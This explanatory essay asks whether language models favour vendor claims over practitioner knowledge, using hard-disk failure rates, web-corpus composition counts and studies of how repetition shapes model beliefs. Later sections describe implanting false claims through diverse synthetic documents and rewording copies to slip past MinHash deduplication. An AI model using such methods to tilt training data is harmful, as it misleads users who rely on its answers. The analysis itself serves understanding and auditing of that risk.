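# How language models weigh vendor marketing against practitioner knowledge in technical domains

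## Vendor text, practitioner knowledge and how a model meets both

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it from the public web. Many products built on these models also search the web before they answer. People ask them practical questions, such as which database suits a payment system, whether one drug is safe alongside another, or how long a pump will last. The writing behind the answers comes partly from the companies that sell these things and partly from the people who work with them.

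Manufacturers pay staff to describe their products in public, while an engineer who has replaced four hundred of those products usually has no reason to publish anything. This leads to a common suspicion that training data contains more marketing than expertise, and that a model's answers favour the seller as a result. Either claim could be false. Marketing may make up less of the web than people suppose, which can be checked by counting, and a model may give little weight to a sentence even if it occurs ten thousand times in the training data.

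### What sellers publish and what users know

Vendor text is what the seller of a product or service publishes, or has others publish on its behalf, such as product pages, press releases, company blogs and paid reviews. Practitioner knowledge is what people know from using, maintaining or testing a product in their work, whether or not anyone has written it down.

Neither term implies that a claim is accurate or inaccurate. A datasheet is vendor text, but it is also the best place to look up a disk's supply voltage. Users can be confident and wrong. Siemroth and Park, in *Are There Manufacturer Differences in Hard-Drive Reliability?*, point out that a typical consumer owns too few disks in a lifetime to learn from experience whether one maker's are better than another's, and that people may be more likely to review a product after a bad experience than after a good one.

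Much practitioner knowledge never reaches the web, because some stays in company records and some is shared only in conversation. Researchers at Google analysed failures across a large population of the company's disks but, as Siemroth and Park note, left out the differences between manufacturers, citing "the proprietary nature of these data". The anthropologist Julian Orr studied Xerox's photocopier technicians in the 1980s. According to Books in Progress, he found that they solved their most baffling faults by discussing them, and that they learned most from "war stories" about earlier repairs.

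Practitioners can tell war stories, but they also have tacit knowledge, which they do not or cannot easily put into words, such as how a bearing feels when it is about to fail. The philosopher Michael Polanyi named the idea in the 1950s. A language model can learn such knowledge only indirectly, through whatever traces it leaves in what people write.

### The reliability of a hard disk

Hard disks make a convenient test case because both sides have published numbers. A manufacturer's datasheet gives a mean time to failure, or MTTF (some makers write MTBF, mean time between failures). In the mid-2000s the figure for high-end disks was typically 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 hours. A million hours is 114 years, and nobody expects a disk to run that long. The number describes a population. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1,000 disks running without pause build up 8,760,000 hours of service in a year, and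 dividing by the MTTF gives the number of failures to expect, a little under nine. As a yearly rate:

8,760 / 1,000,000 = 0.876%, or about 0.88%

At 1,500,000 hours the same division gives 0.58%.

*Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared the failure rates implied by vendor datasheets with replacement records for about 100,000 disks at supercomputing sites and internet companies. Among disks less than five years old, operators replaced an average of 3.01% a year, 3.4 times the highest datasheet rate of 0.88%. Rates for individual groups of disks ranged from 0.5% to 13.5%. Only two groups had rates below those implied by their datasheets. Both consisted of disks less than a year old, and they had 16 replacements in total.

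The newest large set of field figures comes from Backblaze, a cloud storage company that has published failure counts for its own disks for more than 13 years. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports 1,498 failures among 354,415 disks between April and June 2026. Those disks ran for 31,553,350 days, or about 86,400 disk-years, which gives an annualized failure rate of 1.73%. That is high for this fleet, whose rate was 1.36% for all of 2025 and 1.13% for the last quarter of that year (Backblaze, 2026).

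Manufacturers' ratings have meanwhile improved. Toshiba's *MG11 Product Manual* (2024) gives 2,500,000 hours, or 0.35% a year. Seagate advertises the same number of hours for its Exos X24 line under the heading "Superior Reliability", and a Seagate data sheet lists 0.35% for the 24-terabyte model. Backblaze runs more than 9,000 of each maker's 24-terabyte disks, so its counts allow a direct comparison.

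| 24 TB model | Rated yearly failure rate | Disk-years, April to June 2026 | Failures expected at the rated rate | Failures recorded | Field rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba MG11ACA24TE | 0.35% | 2,260 | 8 | 13 | 0.58% |
| Seagate ST24000NM002H | 0.35% | 2,361 | 8 | 78 | 3.30% |

Thirteen failures where the rating predicts eight could be bad luck, since a count at least that high would occur about 6% of the time if disks fail independently. Seventy-eight failures are too many to be bad luck. Wear is a poor explanation because the Seagate disks were a year old on average, but we can't identify a better one from the count alone. A buyer who had only the two ratings could not have told these products apart.

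Datasheet failure rates and field replacement rates measure different things, so the datasheets need not be false. One difference is what counts as a failure. Schroeder and Gibson counted every disk that an operator chose to replace, and many operators replace a disk as soon as it looks doubtful. One disk maker had reported finding nothing wrong with 43% of the disks that customers returned. Seagate's failure rate excludes such returns, along with damage from shock and handling, according to its support page *Hard disk drive reliability and MTBF / AFR*. The same page says that the MTBF seen in the field, with all returns included, is typically 50–60% of the projected figure. A disk rated at 0.88% would therefore have a field rate of roughly 1.5% to 1.8%.

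Operating conditions differ too. Toshiba's 0.35% figure applies at an average surface temperature of 40 °C or less, with no more than 550 terabytes read and written a year. Toshiba's manual lists the 2.5 million hours in its opening paragraph and these conditions two pages later, in footnote 17.

Turning an MTTF into a single yearly rate also assumes that the rate stays constant with age, and makers estimate the MTTF from tests that last weeks or months. In the one system Schroeder and Gibson could follow for five years, replacements climbed steadily, and by the fourth and fifth years they ran at 7 to 10 times the rate the datasheet implied.

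Removing 43% of the replacements, to allow for healthy disks, lowers the replacement rate from 3.01% to about 1.7%, still twice the rated 0.88%. Seagate's 50–60% is largely the same correction made from the other end, so applying both would count it twice. Heat, workload and age may account for the remaining gap, or some ratings may have been optimistic. The replacement records are not enough to tell.

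Field numbers are just as hard to interpret without the conditions behind them. In the third quarter of 2025, Backblaze recorded a failure rate of 16.95% for a 16-terabyte Toshiba model. Technicians had been removing those disks to install new firmware, and the company's rules can count a disk as failed if it drops out of the daily logs and has not returned by the end of the quarter. By the second quarter of 2026, the model's failure rate had fallen to 3.66%.

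Comparing brands is harder still. Adding up Doyle's table by maker gives a failure rate of 4.7% for HGST, a Western Digital brand since 2012, and 2.1% for Seagate. But when Siemroth and Park analysed 443,156 disks from the same company's records, from 2013 to mid-2025, and held age, capacity and temperature constant, HGST disks failed at about 41% of Seagate's rate. The HGST models still in service average five to seven years old, which probably explains most of the difference.

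Someone who runs 10,000 disks would budget for 35, 173 or 330 replacements a year, depending on whether they use an annual rate of 0.35%, 1.73% or 3.30%. The same problem arises with other products. A doctor may be treating a patient with failing kidneys, and the drug's trial may have excluded such patients. A database company measures speed on hardware it tuned itself, while the engineer wants to know what happens when a server fails halfway through a write. A plant may pump gritty water with a pump whose rated output assumes clean water. In each case the seller's figure can be accurate and still be the wrong one to act on, and someone who asks a language model may not know that a second figure exists.

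### Preference, citation, repetition and error

Four different things can make a model's answer look biased towards a seller, and only one of them is a mistake of fact.

A model may prefer one brand, for example by naming Seagate nine times in ten when asked for a 16-terabyte disk. Its answers need not contain any false statements, and a brand preference may even be sound. Recommending Western Digital over Seagate would be consistent with Siemroth and Park's finding that Western Digital's disks failed at about 52% of Seagate's rate. A preference becomes worrying when it depends on the origin of a claim or product rather than its merits. This is called source preference, and detecting it requires holding the content fixed and changing only the apparent source.

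A citation to a vendor's page shows where the model looked, but it is little evidence of whether the answer is right. Seagate's support page, for example, warns bluntly that an MTBF is not a promise of decades of service, so an answer that cited it faithfully would be more cautious than many forum posts. An answer without vendor links is not necessarily independent of vendors. Schroeder and Gibson observed that practitioners usually fall back on manufacturers' figures because the owners of large systems seldom release failure data, so an engineer's blog may repeat a seller's number. A third-party page, meaning one that the company under discussion does not own, may also belong to a competitor or a paid reviewer. Backblaze buys disks and sells storage, so its quarterly reports are both practitioner knowledge about disks and publicity for its own service.

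The model may repeat a vendor claim that is true. For example, "Toshiba rates the MG11 at 2.5 million hours" correctly answers a question about the rating.

A model may also repeat or stretch a vendor's claim until it is false. "These disks last 285 years" is false. "Expect 0.35% of your disks to fail each year", said to someone whose machine room runs at 50 °C, overstates what Toshiba promised. Both are vendor-aligned errors, meaning false or overstated answers that benefit the seller. The direction matters because models also make many mistakes that benefit nobody. A model that quoted 16.95% as that Toshiba disk's normal failure rate would err against the vendor. Evidence of a commercial tilt therefore requires a way to score errors in both directions and an excess of those that favor the vendor.

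Whether it is correct to repeat a vendor's figure often depends on the question. The same 0.35% is right as a rating but wrong as a forecast for a hot, heavily loaded rack. A test that checks only whether the figure appears in the answer will score both uses the same way.

### Four stages at which text can act

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model text from the web, books and code. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. The program repeats this trillions of times. This process rewards predicting the phrase "MTBF of 2.5 million hours" wherever it occurs, but never checks the figure against failures in a real machine room. Parametric knowledge is what the model can afterwards state from its weights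 alone, without reading any document. If a hundred resellers paste the same product description, the model may be trained on the claim a hundred times, although only one party vouched for it. A repetition effect is a rise in a model's acceptance of a claim that comes from such copying, with no new independent evidence.

In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on ratings, in which people or other models pick the better of two answers. A rater who has never run a storage system might prefer the crisp "0.35% a year", while one who has might prefer a paragraph about temperature and age. Over many ratings, either preference could shape how the model answers questions about products that no rater saw.

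Retrieval happens after training, when someone asks a question. The system searches the web or a private collection and gives the model a few documents. For "how reliable is the Exos X24?" the search might return Seagate's product page, a shop listing, or the Backblaze table that lists the 24-terabyte version with a 3.30% failure rate. A document that the search doesn't return can't inform the answer at this stage, and the model may have only what it learned in training to draw on.

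The remaining stage is reading. The prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, now contains the user's question and the documents. These documents may conflict, with one giving 0.35% and another 3.30%. The model may repeat one figure, report both, or explain why they differ. Its options depend on which text the earlier step delivered. Many systems cut documents into short passages and pass on only some of them, so the first page of Toshiba's manual can reach the model without footnote 17.

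The same wrong answer, such as "Expect 0.35%", can therefore come from the model's weights, from a habit that raters rewarded, from a search that found only sellers' pages, or from a poor reading of a good set of documents. Asking the question again with search switched off separates some of these cases. If the model still answers 0.35%, the figure is probably in its weights, and improving the search may not be enough to correct the answer.

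## How much web training text is promotional

Whether the web contains more marketing than expert writing is hard to measure, because web pages aren't labeled with who wrote them or why, and there are too many for people to sort by hand.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents WebOrganizer, which uses language models to sort web pages by topic and format. Each page gets one of 24 topics, such as Hardware or Health, and one of 24 formats, such as Product Page or Q&A Forum. A page's format describes its style, purpose and origin, so it roughly indicates whether a seller or a user wrote the text.

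### How WebOrganizer sorts pages

The pages come from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that most open training sets draw on. Wettig and colleagues started with about 1.6 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. They used simple rules to filter out noisy pages and then removed duplicates, which left 200 billion tokens. The shares below describe those remaining tokens, before the quality filters that many developers apply next, which change the proportions again.

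The researchers gave Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, a page's address and text, descriptions of the 24 categories, and five worked examples of awkward cases, and asked it to choose the single best category. Labelling the whole corpus this way would have cost far too much, so they trained a classifier thousands of times smaller to imitate the model. They trained it first on a million pages labelled by a cheaper Llama model, then on 80,000 labelled by the large one.

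On pages held back for testing, the classifier agreed with the large model on topic 93.5% of the time and on format 91.8% of the time. Agreement on its weakest format was 80.5%. These scores exclude pages where the large model was less than 75% confident, which made up 21% of pages for format. They also measure agreement with the large model rather than correctness.

Human labels would not have been a much more reliable standard. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) asked six people to label 1,150 documents under four sets of categories, one of them WebOrganizer's formats. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labelers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54, averaged over the four sets, while two large language models scored 0.81 with each other. The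 models agreed more than the people did, but they could be making the same mistakes.

### Which side is larger

Wettig and colleagues' figures for the formats that matter most here are as follows.

| Formats in which sellers often write | Share of corpus | Formats in which users and experts often write | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | Personal blogs | 22.9% |
| Organisations' news | 3.4% | Comment sections | 8.3% |
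| Listicles | 3.1% | Tutorials | 3.6% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | Academic writing | 2.7% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | User reviews | 1.9% |
| | | Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% |
| | | Documentation | 0.6% |

Promotional text, counted as product pages, organisations' news, spam and "about" pages, adds up to 18.8%. That is 1.7 times the 11.0% for comments, reviews and question-and-answer forums, where people most plainly report their own experience. Adding tutorials, academic writing and documentation brings the practitioners' total to 17.9%, so close to 18.8% that labelling errors could reverse the order. Adding personal blogs brings it to 40.8%, more than twice the promotional total.

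The result therefore depends on blogs, which are a very mixed category. It covers any text in which an individual relates experiences and opinions, including both holiday diaries and a systems administrator's account of a failed disk array. If we start from the 11.0% count, about a third of all blog text would have to be practitioner knowledge to equal the amount of promotion, which seems too much to expect, but if we start from 17.9%, only 4% would have to be.

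Listicles and documentation are also hard to classify. A listicle such as "10 best backup tools" may come from a journalist, a paid affiliate or one of the ten companies listed. The maker of a program usually writes its reference manual, so the manual is vendor text, although engineers rely on it. If listicles and documentation both count as vendor text, the totals without blogs become 22.5% and 17.3%.

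The categories also don't cleanly separate promotional text from other text. "Product page" includes university course descriptions, and the two formats for organisations include charities, universities and government agencies, so 18.8% overstates what companies publish to sell things. But some promotional text falls under other categories. Product catalogues are grouped with site maps and search results under "content listing" (7.9%), a newspaper story that repeats a press release counts as news, and paid praise for a product on someone's own site counts as a personal blog.

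These figures don't support the claim that most training text is marketing. Even if every listicle, manual, catalogue and customer support page counted as marketing, the total would be 31.2%. Whether there is more marketing than practitioner knowledge is less clear, and depends mainly on what one assumes the blogs contain.

### The balance within one technical subject

Hardware makes up 2.1% of the corpus, industrial subjects 1.7%, software 2.7% and health 6.5%, compared with 8.1% for entertainment and 7.3% for sport. Because hardware is such a small share, its mix of formats could be very different from the overall mix without changing the overall figures much.

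Wettig and colleagues compared topics with formats, but they published scores for how strongly each pair is associated, not the share of text each pair makes up. A score of 0 means that the topic and format are unrelated, and 1 means that they always occur together. Most scores are close to 0, but the score for software development and documentation is higher, which fits the impression that programmers write down more of what they know than people in trades such as pump fitting do.

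A score close to 0 can still hide a large difference. The formula is:

score = log(actual share / expected share) / log(1 / actual share)

If topic and format were unrelated, hardware product pages would make up 2.1% × 11.5% = 0.24% of the corpus. Suppose this pair scored 0.1, which would barely show on a chart. By the formula, these pages would then make up 0.42% of the corpus, and their share of hardware text would be 20% instead of 11.5%. A score near zero is therefore no reason to assume that the corpus-wide balance holds for disks or pumps.

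Two newer collections contain the labels needed for a direct count. For one of them, Hojel and colleagues labelled 23.6 billion English documents by format, using WebOrganizer's categories, and by subject, using codes modelled on library classification, in which 61 stands for medicine and 62 for engineering. Anyone with the computing power could use these labels to calculate what fraction of the medical documents are product pages. Hojel and colleagues say a comparable query takes less than 15 minutes to write.

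Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) released more than three billion document annotations in *propella-1*. Each includes a five-level rating of commercial bias and one or more of 37 business sectors, among them hardware, manufacturing and pharmaceuticals. The rating measures promotion more directly than a format label does, because it judges how far commercial interest shapes any kind of page. It could catch a paid mattress review on a personal blog. But the three published analyses compare data sources, quality tiers and languages, not sectors. The ratings also come from a small model trained to imitate larger ones, and the researchers checked it against another model, Gemini 3 Pro. A reliable count by sector would need a sample that people had read, and because no one has published one, any ratio quoted for pumps or databases is a guess.

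### Other crawls, other shares

The share of promotional text also depends on how a corpus was collected. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, ran one classifier over several older collections. He found that promotion made up 11.05% of ukWac, a broad crawl of British websites, but only 1.96% of OpenWebText, a collection of pages whose links received at least three upvotes on Reddit. Readers rarely upvote advertisements, so a corpus built from links people chose to share starts with far less marketing than a broad crawl.

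The share of promotional text also varies by language. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) sorted web text in 104 languages by register, the kind of writing that suits a given purpose. In most languages, the most common register was narrative, mainly news reports. In the larger European languages, persuasive text was at least as common, and much of it was "description with intent to sell".

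In the previous version of the collection, the most common narrower types were blogs and encyclopedia articles. Oepen and colleagues think the change comes partly from stricter removal of duplicates, since the old version had probably kept many copies of the same Wikipedia pages from successive crawls. Cleaning therefore doesn't always reduce the share of marketing text, and here it seems to have increased it by removing duplicates of other pages.

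Idahl and colleagues compared text in six languages, all processed the same way, and commercial bias was one of the two properties that varied most. They think the differences come from what people publish in each language. The share of promotional text measured in English may therefore be a poor estimate for Finnish or Italian.

The 11.5% figure for product pages also comes from a time when the web had little AI-written text. According to Hojel and colleagues, the last crawl in the pool that WebOrganizer's pages come from dates from the end of 2022, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year.

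Liang and colleagues (2025) used shifts in word frequencies to estimate how much text came from language models. By late 2024, their estimates were up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and about 18% in consumer complaints to a US financial regulator. Both sellers and customers had started using the tools, so a rise in AI-written text doesn't by itself show that sellers' share of web text has grown. Making text easier to produce probably benefits whoever wants to publish the most pages, but these estimates don't test that.

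### Why practitioners publish so little

Some practitioner knowledge is tacit, so little of it is written down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found that none had succeeded from published papers alone, and that those whose lasers worked had been in contact with people who had already built one. In 2001 he described a more extreme case, in which physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Although their papers were available throughout, about 20 years passed before a Western group could repeat the result, after the two sides had spent time in each other's laboratories.

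Other knowledge is easy to write down, but companies don't publish it. Google, for example, withheld its failure figures for each disk maker. An engineer who publishes an account of a failure may embarrass an employer, a customer and a supplier. Nobody can measure how much companies withhold.

Software licences can forbid customers from publishing test results, while the vendor remains free to publish its own. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published speed tests of several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that barred customers from publishing test results without its consent. Other database companies copied it, and such terms are now known as DeWitt clauses. They are why research papers compare products under names like "DBMS-X".

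These clauses do not always last. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security software company Network Associates from using a similar ban on tests and reviews, and in 2021 the data company Databricks dropped its own DeWitt clause. But an engineer who is unsure whether a clause is enforceable has little to gain by testing it in court.

Public forums used to make up for some of this. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, people described faults in named products and others replied with what had worked. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity there fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The decline continued, and by spring 2025 the site received about as many questions a month as in 2009, soon after it opened. The old answers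 are still in the training data, but products released since the decline began have fewer public reports of faults and fixes, so a model may have little to learn from besides the maker's own pages.

Many of these conversations now take place in chat groups on services such as Discord and Slack. Answers there may be as good as those on public forums, but crawlers usually can't reach them because they are behind a login. This also makes it hard to measure how much of the conversation has moved.

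Websites can also refuse crawlers, usually through a file called robots.txt that lists which programs may read which pages. Longpre and colleagues (2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used training set from 2019. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, new restrictions closed off about 5% of its text, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. A company that wants customers to find its products has less reason to refuse crawlers than a newspaper or forum that hopes to charge for its archive, so the restrictions probably remove more independent text than marketing.

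The largest developers can still pay for some of that text. Reddit, whose discussions include much first-hand experience with products, signed licensing deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024 and tightened its rules for other crawlers. Commercial models may therefore have learned from more practitioner text than counts of open web data suggest, though their developers seldom publish the proportions.

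## How repetition in training data becomes a model's answer

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 pages that state a yearly failure rate for one model of disk. Of these, 900 give the maker's figure of 0.35%, and the other 100, written by people who run the disks, give 3.30%. The wording of the pages doesn't show who wrote them.

### The frequency baseline

The training program scores each prediction with a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives "0.35%" a probability of p and "3.30%" the rest, then over these pages:

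average penalty = −0.9 × ln(p) − 0.1 × ln(1 − p)

The average loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.47 at p = 0.99. It is lowest at p = 0.9, where its slope, −0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), is zero. The same holds for any other split, so if a model has no clue about the source, the probability it gives each claim approaches that claim's share of the training data, which is called the frequency baseline.

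A chat system still has to turn a probability of 0.9 into one answer. If it draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, nine users in ten get the vendor's figure. If it always gives the most likely answer, every user does. Many systems do something in between, using a "temperature" setting that raises the odds of the most likely answer. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 9:1 to 81:1, so 98.8% of users get the vendor's 0.35%. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that always giving the most likely answer maximises accuracy if the probability is the chance of being right, but here the probability is only the share of pages that give the vendor's figure.

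The user's wording can reverse the result. Suppose the words "in field use" occur in 2% of the 900 vendor pages (18 pages) and 50% of the 100 practitioner pages (50 pages). For a question that contains those words, only these 68 pages are relevant, and the probability of the vendor's figure falls to 18/68, or about 0.26. A system that takes the most likely answer now gives the practitioners' figure, 3.30%, every time. To overturn a 9:1 majority, a phrase has to be more than nine times as common in practitioner pages as in vendor pages, and this one is 25 times as common.

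Removing duplicates has a similar effect. If the 900 vendor pages are copies of 30 texts and the developer keeps one copy of each, the probability is 30/130, or about 0.23.

### What an ideal reader would count

To judge a claim about disk failure rates, an ideal reader estimates each report's likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The reader then multiplies the starting odds that the claim is true by the ratio for each independent report, counting all copies of one press release as a single report.

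The numbers in this example are invented. A reader starts at even odds on the claim that fewer than 1% of these disks fail in a year of ordinary use. The maker will probably publish a flattering rating either way, with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.80 if it is false. The ratio is 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19, so seeing the rating raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 54%. The other 899 copies of the rating add no evidence. A reader who mistook all 900 for independent reports would raise this ratio to the 900th power and get odds of roughly 10^67 to 1.

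Now three operators who don't know each other each report a failure rate above 1%. If an operator would post such a report with probability 0.10 when the claim is true and 0.40 when it is false, each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. The odds become 1.19 × 0.25³ = 0.019, and the probability that the claim is true drops to about 2%.

Weighing evidence this way doesn't automatically favor practitioners. People who have a bad experience may post about it regardless of the general failure rate, so the probability of a complaint might be 0.30 if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false. Three complaints would then leave a 33% probability that the claim is true. Three engineers who quote the same Backblaze table count as one report.

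Removing duplicates brings the training data closer to one text per independent source, but it would still leave 30 differently worded texts from one press office. A model would treat them as one source only if it had learned something about where texts come from, and whether models learn this is a separate question.

### Facts that appear rarely

The early evidence on frequency concerns undisputed facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

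Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They found that human raters who had the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice on C4, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost few, because the model had already done badly on them.

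The count is rough. In a hand check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, the retraining makes it likely that frequency causes the difference. A field observation recorded in only ten forum posts may therefore never appear in the model's answers, even if no vendor contradicts it.

### Training on contradictory claims

In a more recent experiment, *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) took finished Qwen2.5 models and trained them further on texts about 52 facts they already knew. The texts imitated news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and similar sources, and each gave either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, such as the tiger being the fastest animal. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were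 false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

These rates look lower than the baseline, but 25–35% of the answers matched neither version. If 30% of answers are excluded for that reason, the false answer makes up roughly 10%, 43% and at least 79% of the rest, which is fairly close to its share of the texts. The averages hide abrupt changes, in which a model kept one answer for a long stretch of training and then switched within a few checkpoints. With only false texts, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Answers changed more on concrete, well-known facts than on specialised ones.

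In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch so that they had no prior knowledge. Each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another a single false rule produced every error of a given type, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov then measured how much probability the models gave the correct solution compared with all the wrong solutions the generator could have written. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution exactly 50%.

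In an 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution received 59.0% against random errors but 48.8% against the consistent false rule, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. Being correct therefore gave it no advantage over the false rule. Results on ordinary prose were similar. When a fixed scheme swapped the names in half the Wikipedia paragraphs in a corpus, turning every "France" into "Japan", the models favoured the true version in only 46–49% of pairs.

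Krestnikov also made the correct solution a minority, by adding more random errors for each problem.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct solution's share if the model matches frequencies | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

In the last row, the wrong solutions outnumber the correct one four to one, but they differ from each other. Even if the four share all the remaining probability, they average 16% each, well below the correct solution's 36.1%. When the wrong solutions instead followed one consistent false rule and made up 60% of the total, the smallest model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% of pairs when they made up 70% of the total, and 90% when they made up 80%.

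A majority claim therefore wins when the pages supporting it all give the same answer, but a minority claim can survive when the majority is split among different answers. This could easily favour a vendor. A disk maker's figure of 0.35% is identical on every page, while operators report 0.58%, 1.73% or 3.30%, depending on the disk, its age and the room. Suppose only 400 of 1,000 pages carry the vendor's figure and the other 600 are split evenly among six field figures. Each field figure appears on 100 pages, so a system that picks the most likely answer will give 0.35% every time, although most pages disagree.

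Predictability may also matter. In another test, Krestnikov let a visible digit in each problem determine which wrong answer appeared. The correct solution's share fell to 43–45%, from 55–57% with random errors, though it was still more probable than the wrong answer the rule picked. Dividing 8,760 hours by the MTTF is also a rule, and it gives a failure rate for every disk, whereas a model has to learn field rates disk by disk. No one has shown that product claims follow the same pattern as faulty algebra, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, lost to the correct answer by 55.6% to 44.4%, and this exception remains unexplained.

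### When a model misses the cue

The calculation that gave 0.26 assumes that the model makes full use of the words "in field use", but models often don't. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) describes a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because "North Korea" influenced the answer far more than "singer" did.

To measure the effect, they trained models on artificial statements that came in pairs. The two statements in a pair shared most of their wording and differed in a short cue, which determined the right ending. None of the statements was false, but one kind was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The researchers then counted how often a model gave the common ending in response to the rare cue, and divided by how often it gave that ending in response to its proper cue. This relative error rate, R, grew with the logarithm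 of the imbalance P:

R = α × log(P / P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 adds as much error as going from 5:1 to 50:1.

R also grew as the question got longer relative to its cue. In "What is the failure rate of the Exos X24 in field use?" the cue is 3 words out of 12, a ratio of 4. In "What is the field failure rate of the Exos X24?" it is 1 word out of 10, a ratio of 10, so a model should be more likely to miss it. If the finding carries over to real questions, a user who writes a sentence about the load, temperature and age of the disks has a better chance of getting the practitioner's figure than one who adds a single adjective. A model that ignores the cue stays at 0.9.

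### Style and variety

When conflicting claims are equally frequent, writing style can also affect which one a model favors. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting biographies, with five texts for each version. After training on these, Llama-2-7B gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the social-media version in 60.7% of test statements. It gave correctly spelled text a higher probability than misspelled text in 59.5%. The split between newspaper and scientific-report styles was nearly even, at 50.3%. Press releases are usually formal and free of spelling mistakes, and forum posts by technicians often aren't, so style probably adds a little to the vendor's share. The effect, about 60 to 40, is small compared with a 9:1 difference in page counts.

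The variety of documents that repeat a claim also affects how widely a model applies it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes an experiment that implanted false claims in a model by training it on 40,000 documents, varying only how diverse those documents were. Diversity made little difference when researchers asked about a claim directly, but the claim spread much further into the model's answers to related questions with varied documents than with paraphrases of one text. A vendor that issues a press release, a buyer's guide, a case study and a set of frequently asked questions may thus lead a model both to repeat "0.35%" and to rely on the figure when someone asks how many spare disks to buy.

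### Larger models

Larger models tend to recall rare facts better. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy in the BLOOM family rose steadily with the logarithm of model size on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents.

Larger models have not handled competing claims better so far. In the experiments of Churina and colleagues, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave false answers most often, about 64% of the time. Krestnikov's results barely changed between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, with the correct solution receiving 54–57% against random errors and 49–51% against the consistent rule. Li and colleagues found that the preference for newspaper style increased with model size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models missed the rare cue more often, and *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024),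 an earlier study of five fine-tuned models, found the same.

The largest model in these tests of competing claims had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so extrapolating the results to those systems is risky. An error rate that rises with the logarithm of model size must eventually level off, since it can't exceed 100%. Leading systems can also work through a question at length before answering, which may help them notice a cue they would otherwise miss.

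### Copies that survive cleaning

Web data contains many copies of the same text, and some of the most repeated text is advertising. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence promoting wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, whose makers had already tried to remove repeated text. One cluster contained 250,933 near-identical pages. Much of the near-duplicate text was computer-generated and differed only in the names of places, businesses or products, such as a flight advert repeated with different airports. Near-duplicates made up 3.04% of C4 and 13.63% of a news collection, in which many sites carried the same agency story.

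Removing near-duplicates from training data reduces verbatim copying but does not eliminate it. A model that Lee and colleagues trained on the original C4 dataset copied 1.9% of its unprompted output word for word from long passages in the training data, against 0.2% for one trained without near-duplicates. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) re-examined these models and found that, even after near-duplicates were removed, passages that had occurred at least 408 times in the original data were easier to extract than less repeated ones.

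Light rewording helps copies escape. A common method, MinHash, estimates what fraction s of the five-word sequences in two pages the pages have in common. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, the chance of flagging a pair is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

When two documents have 80% of their combined five-word sequences in common, the deduplication filter has a 99.5% chance of flagging them as possible duplicates. Changing one word in every twenty breaks a quarter of the sequences in a copy, which lowers the overlap to 60% and the chance to 1.6%. A reseller could easily change that much by swapping a few adjectives in a product description.

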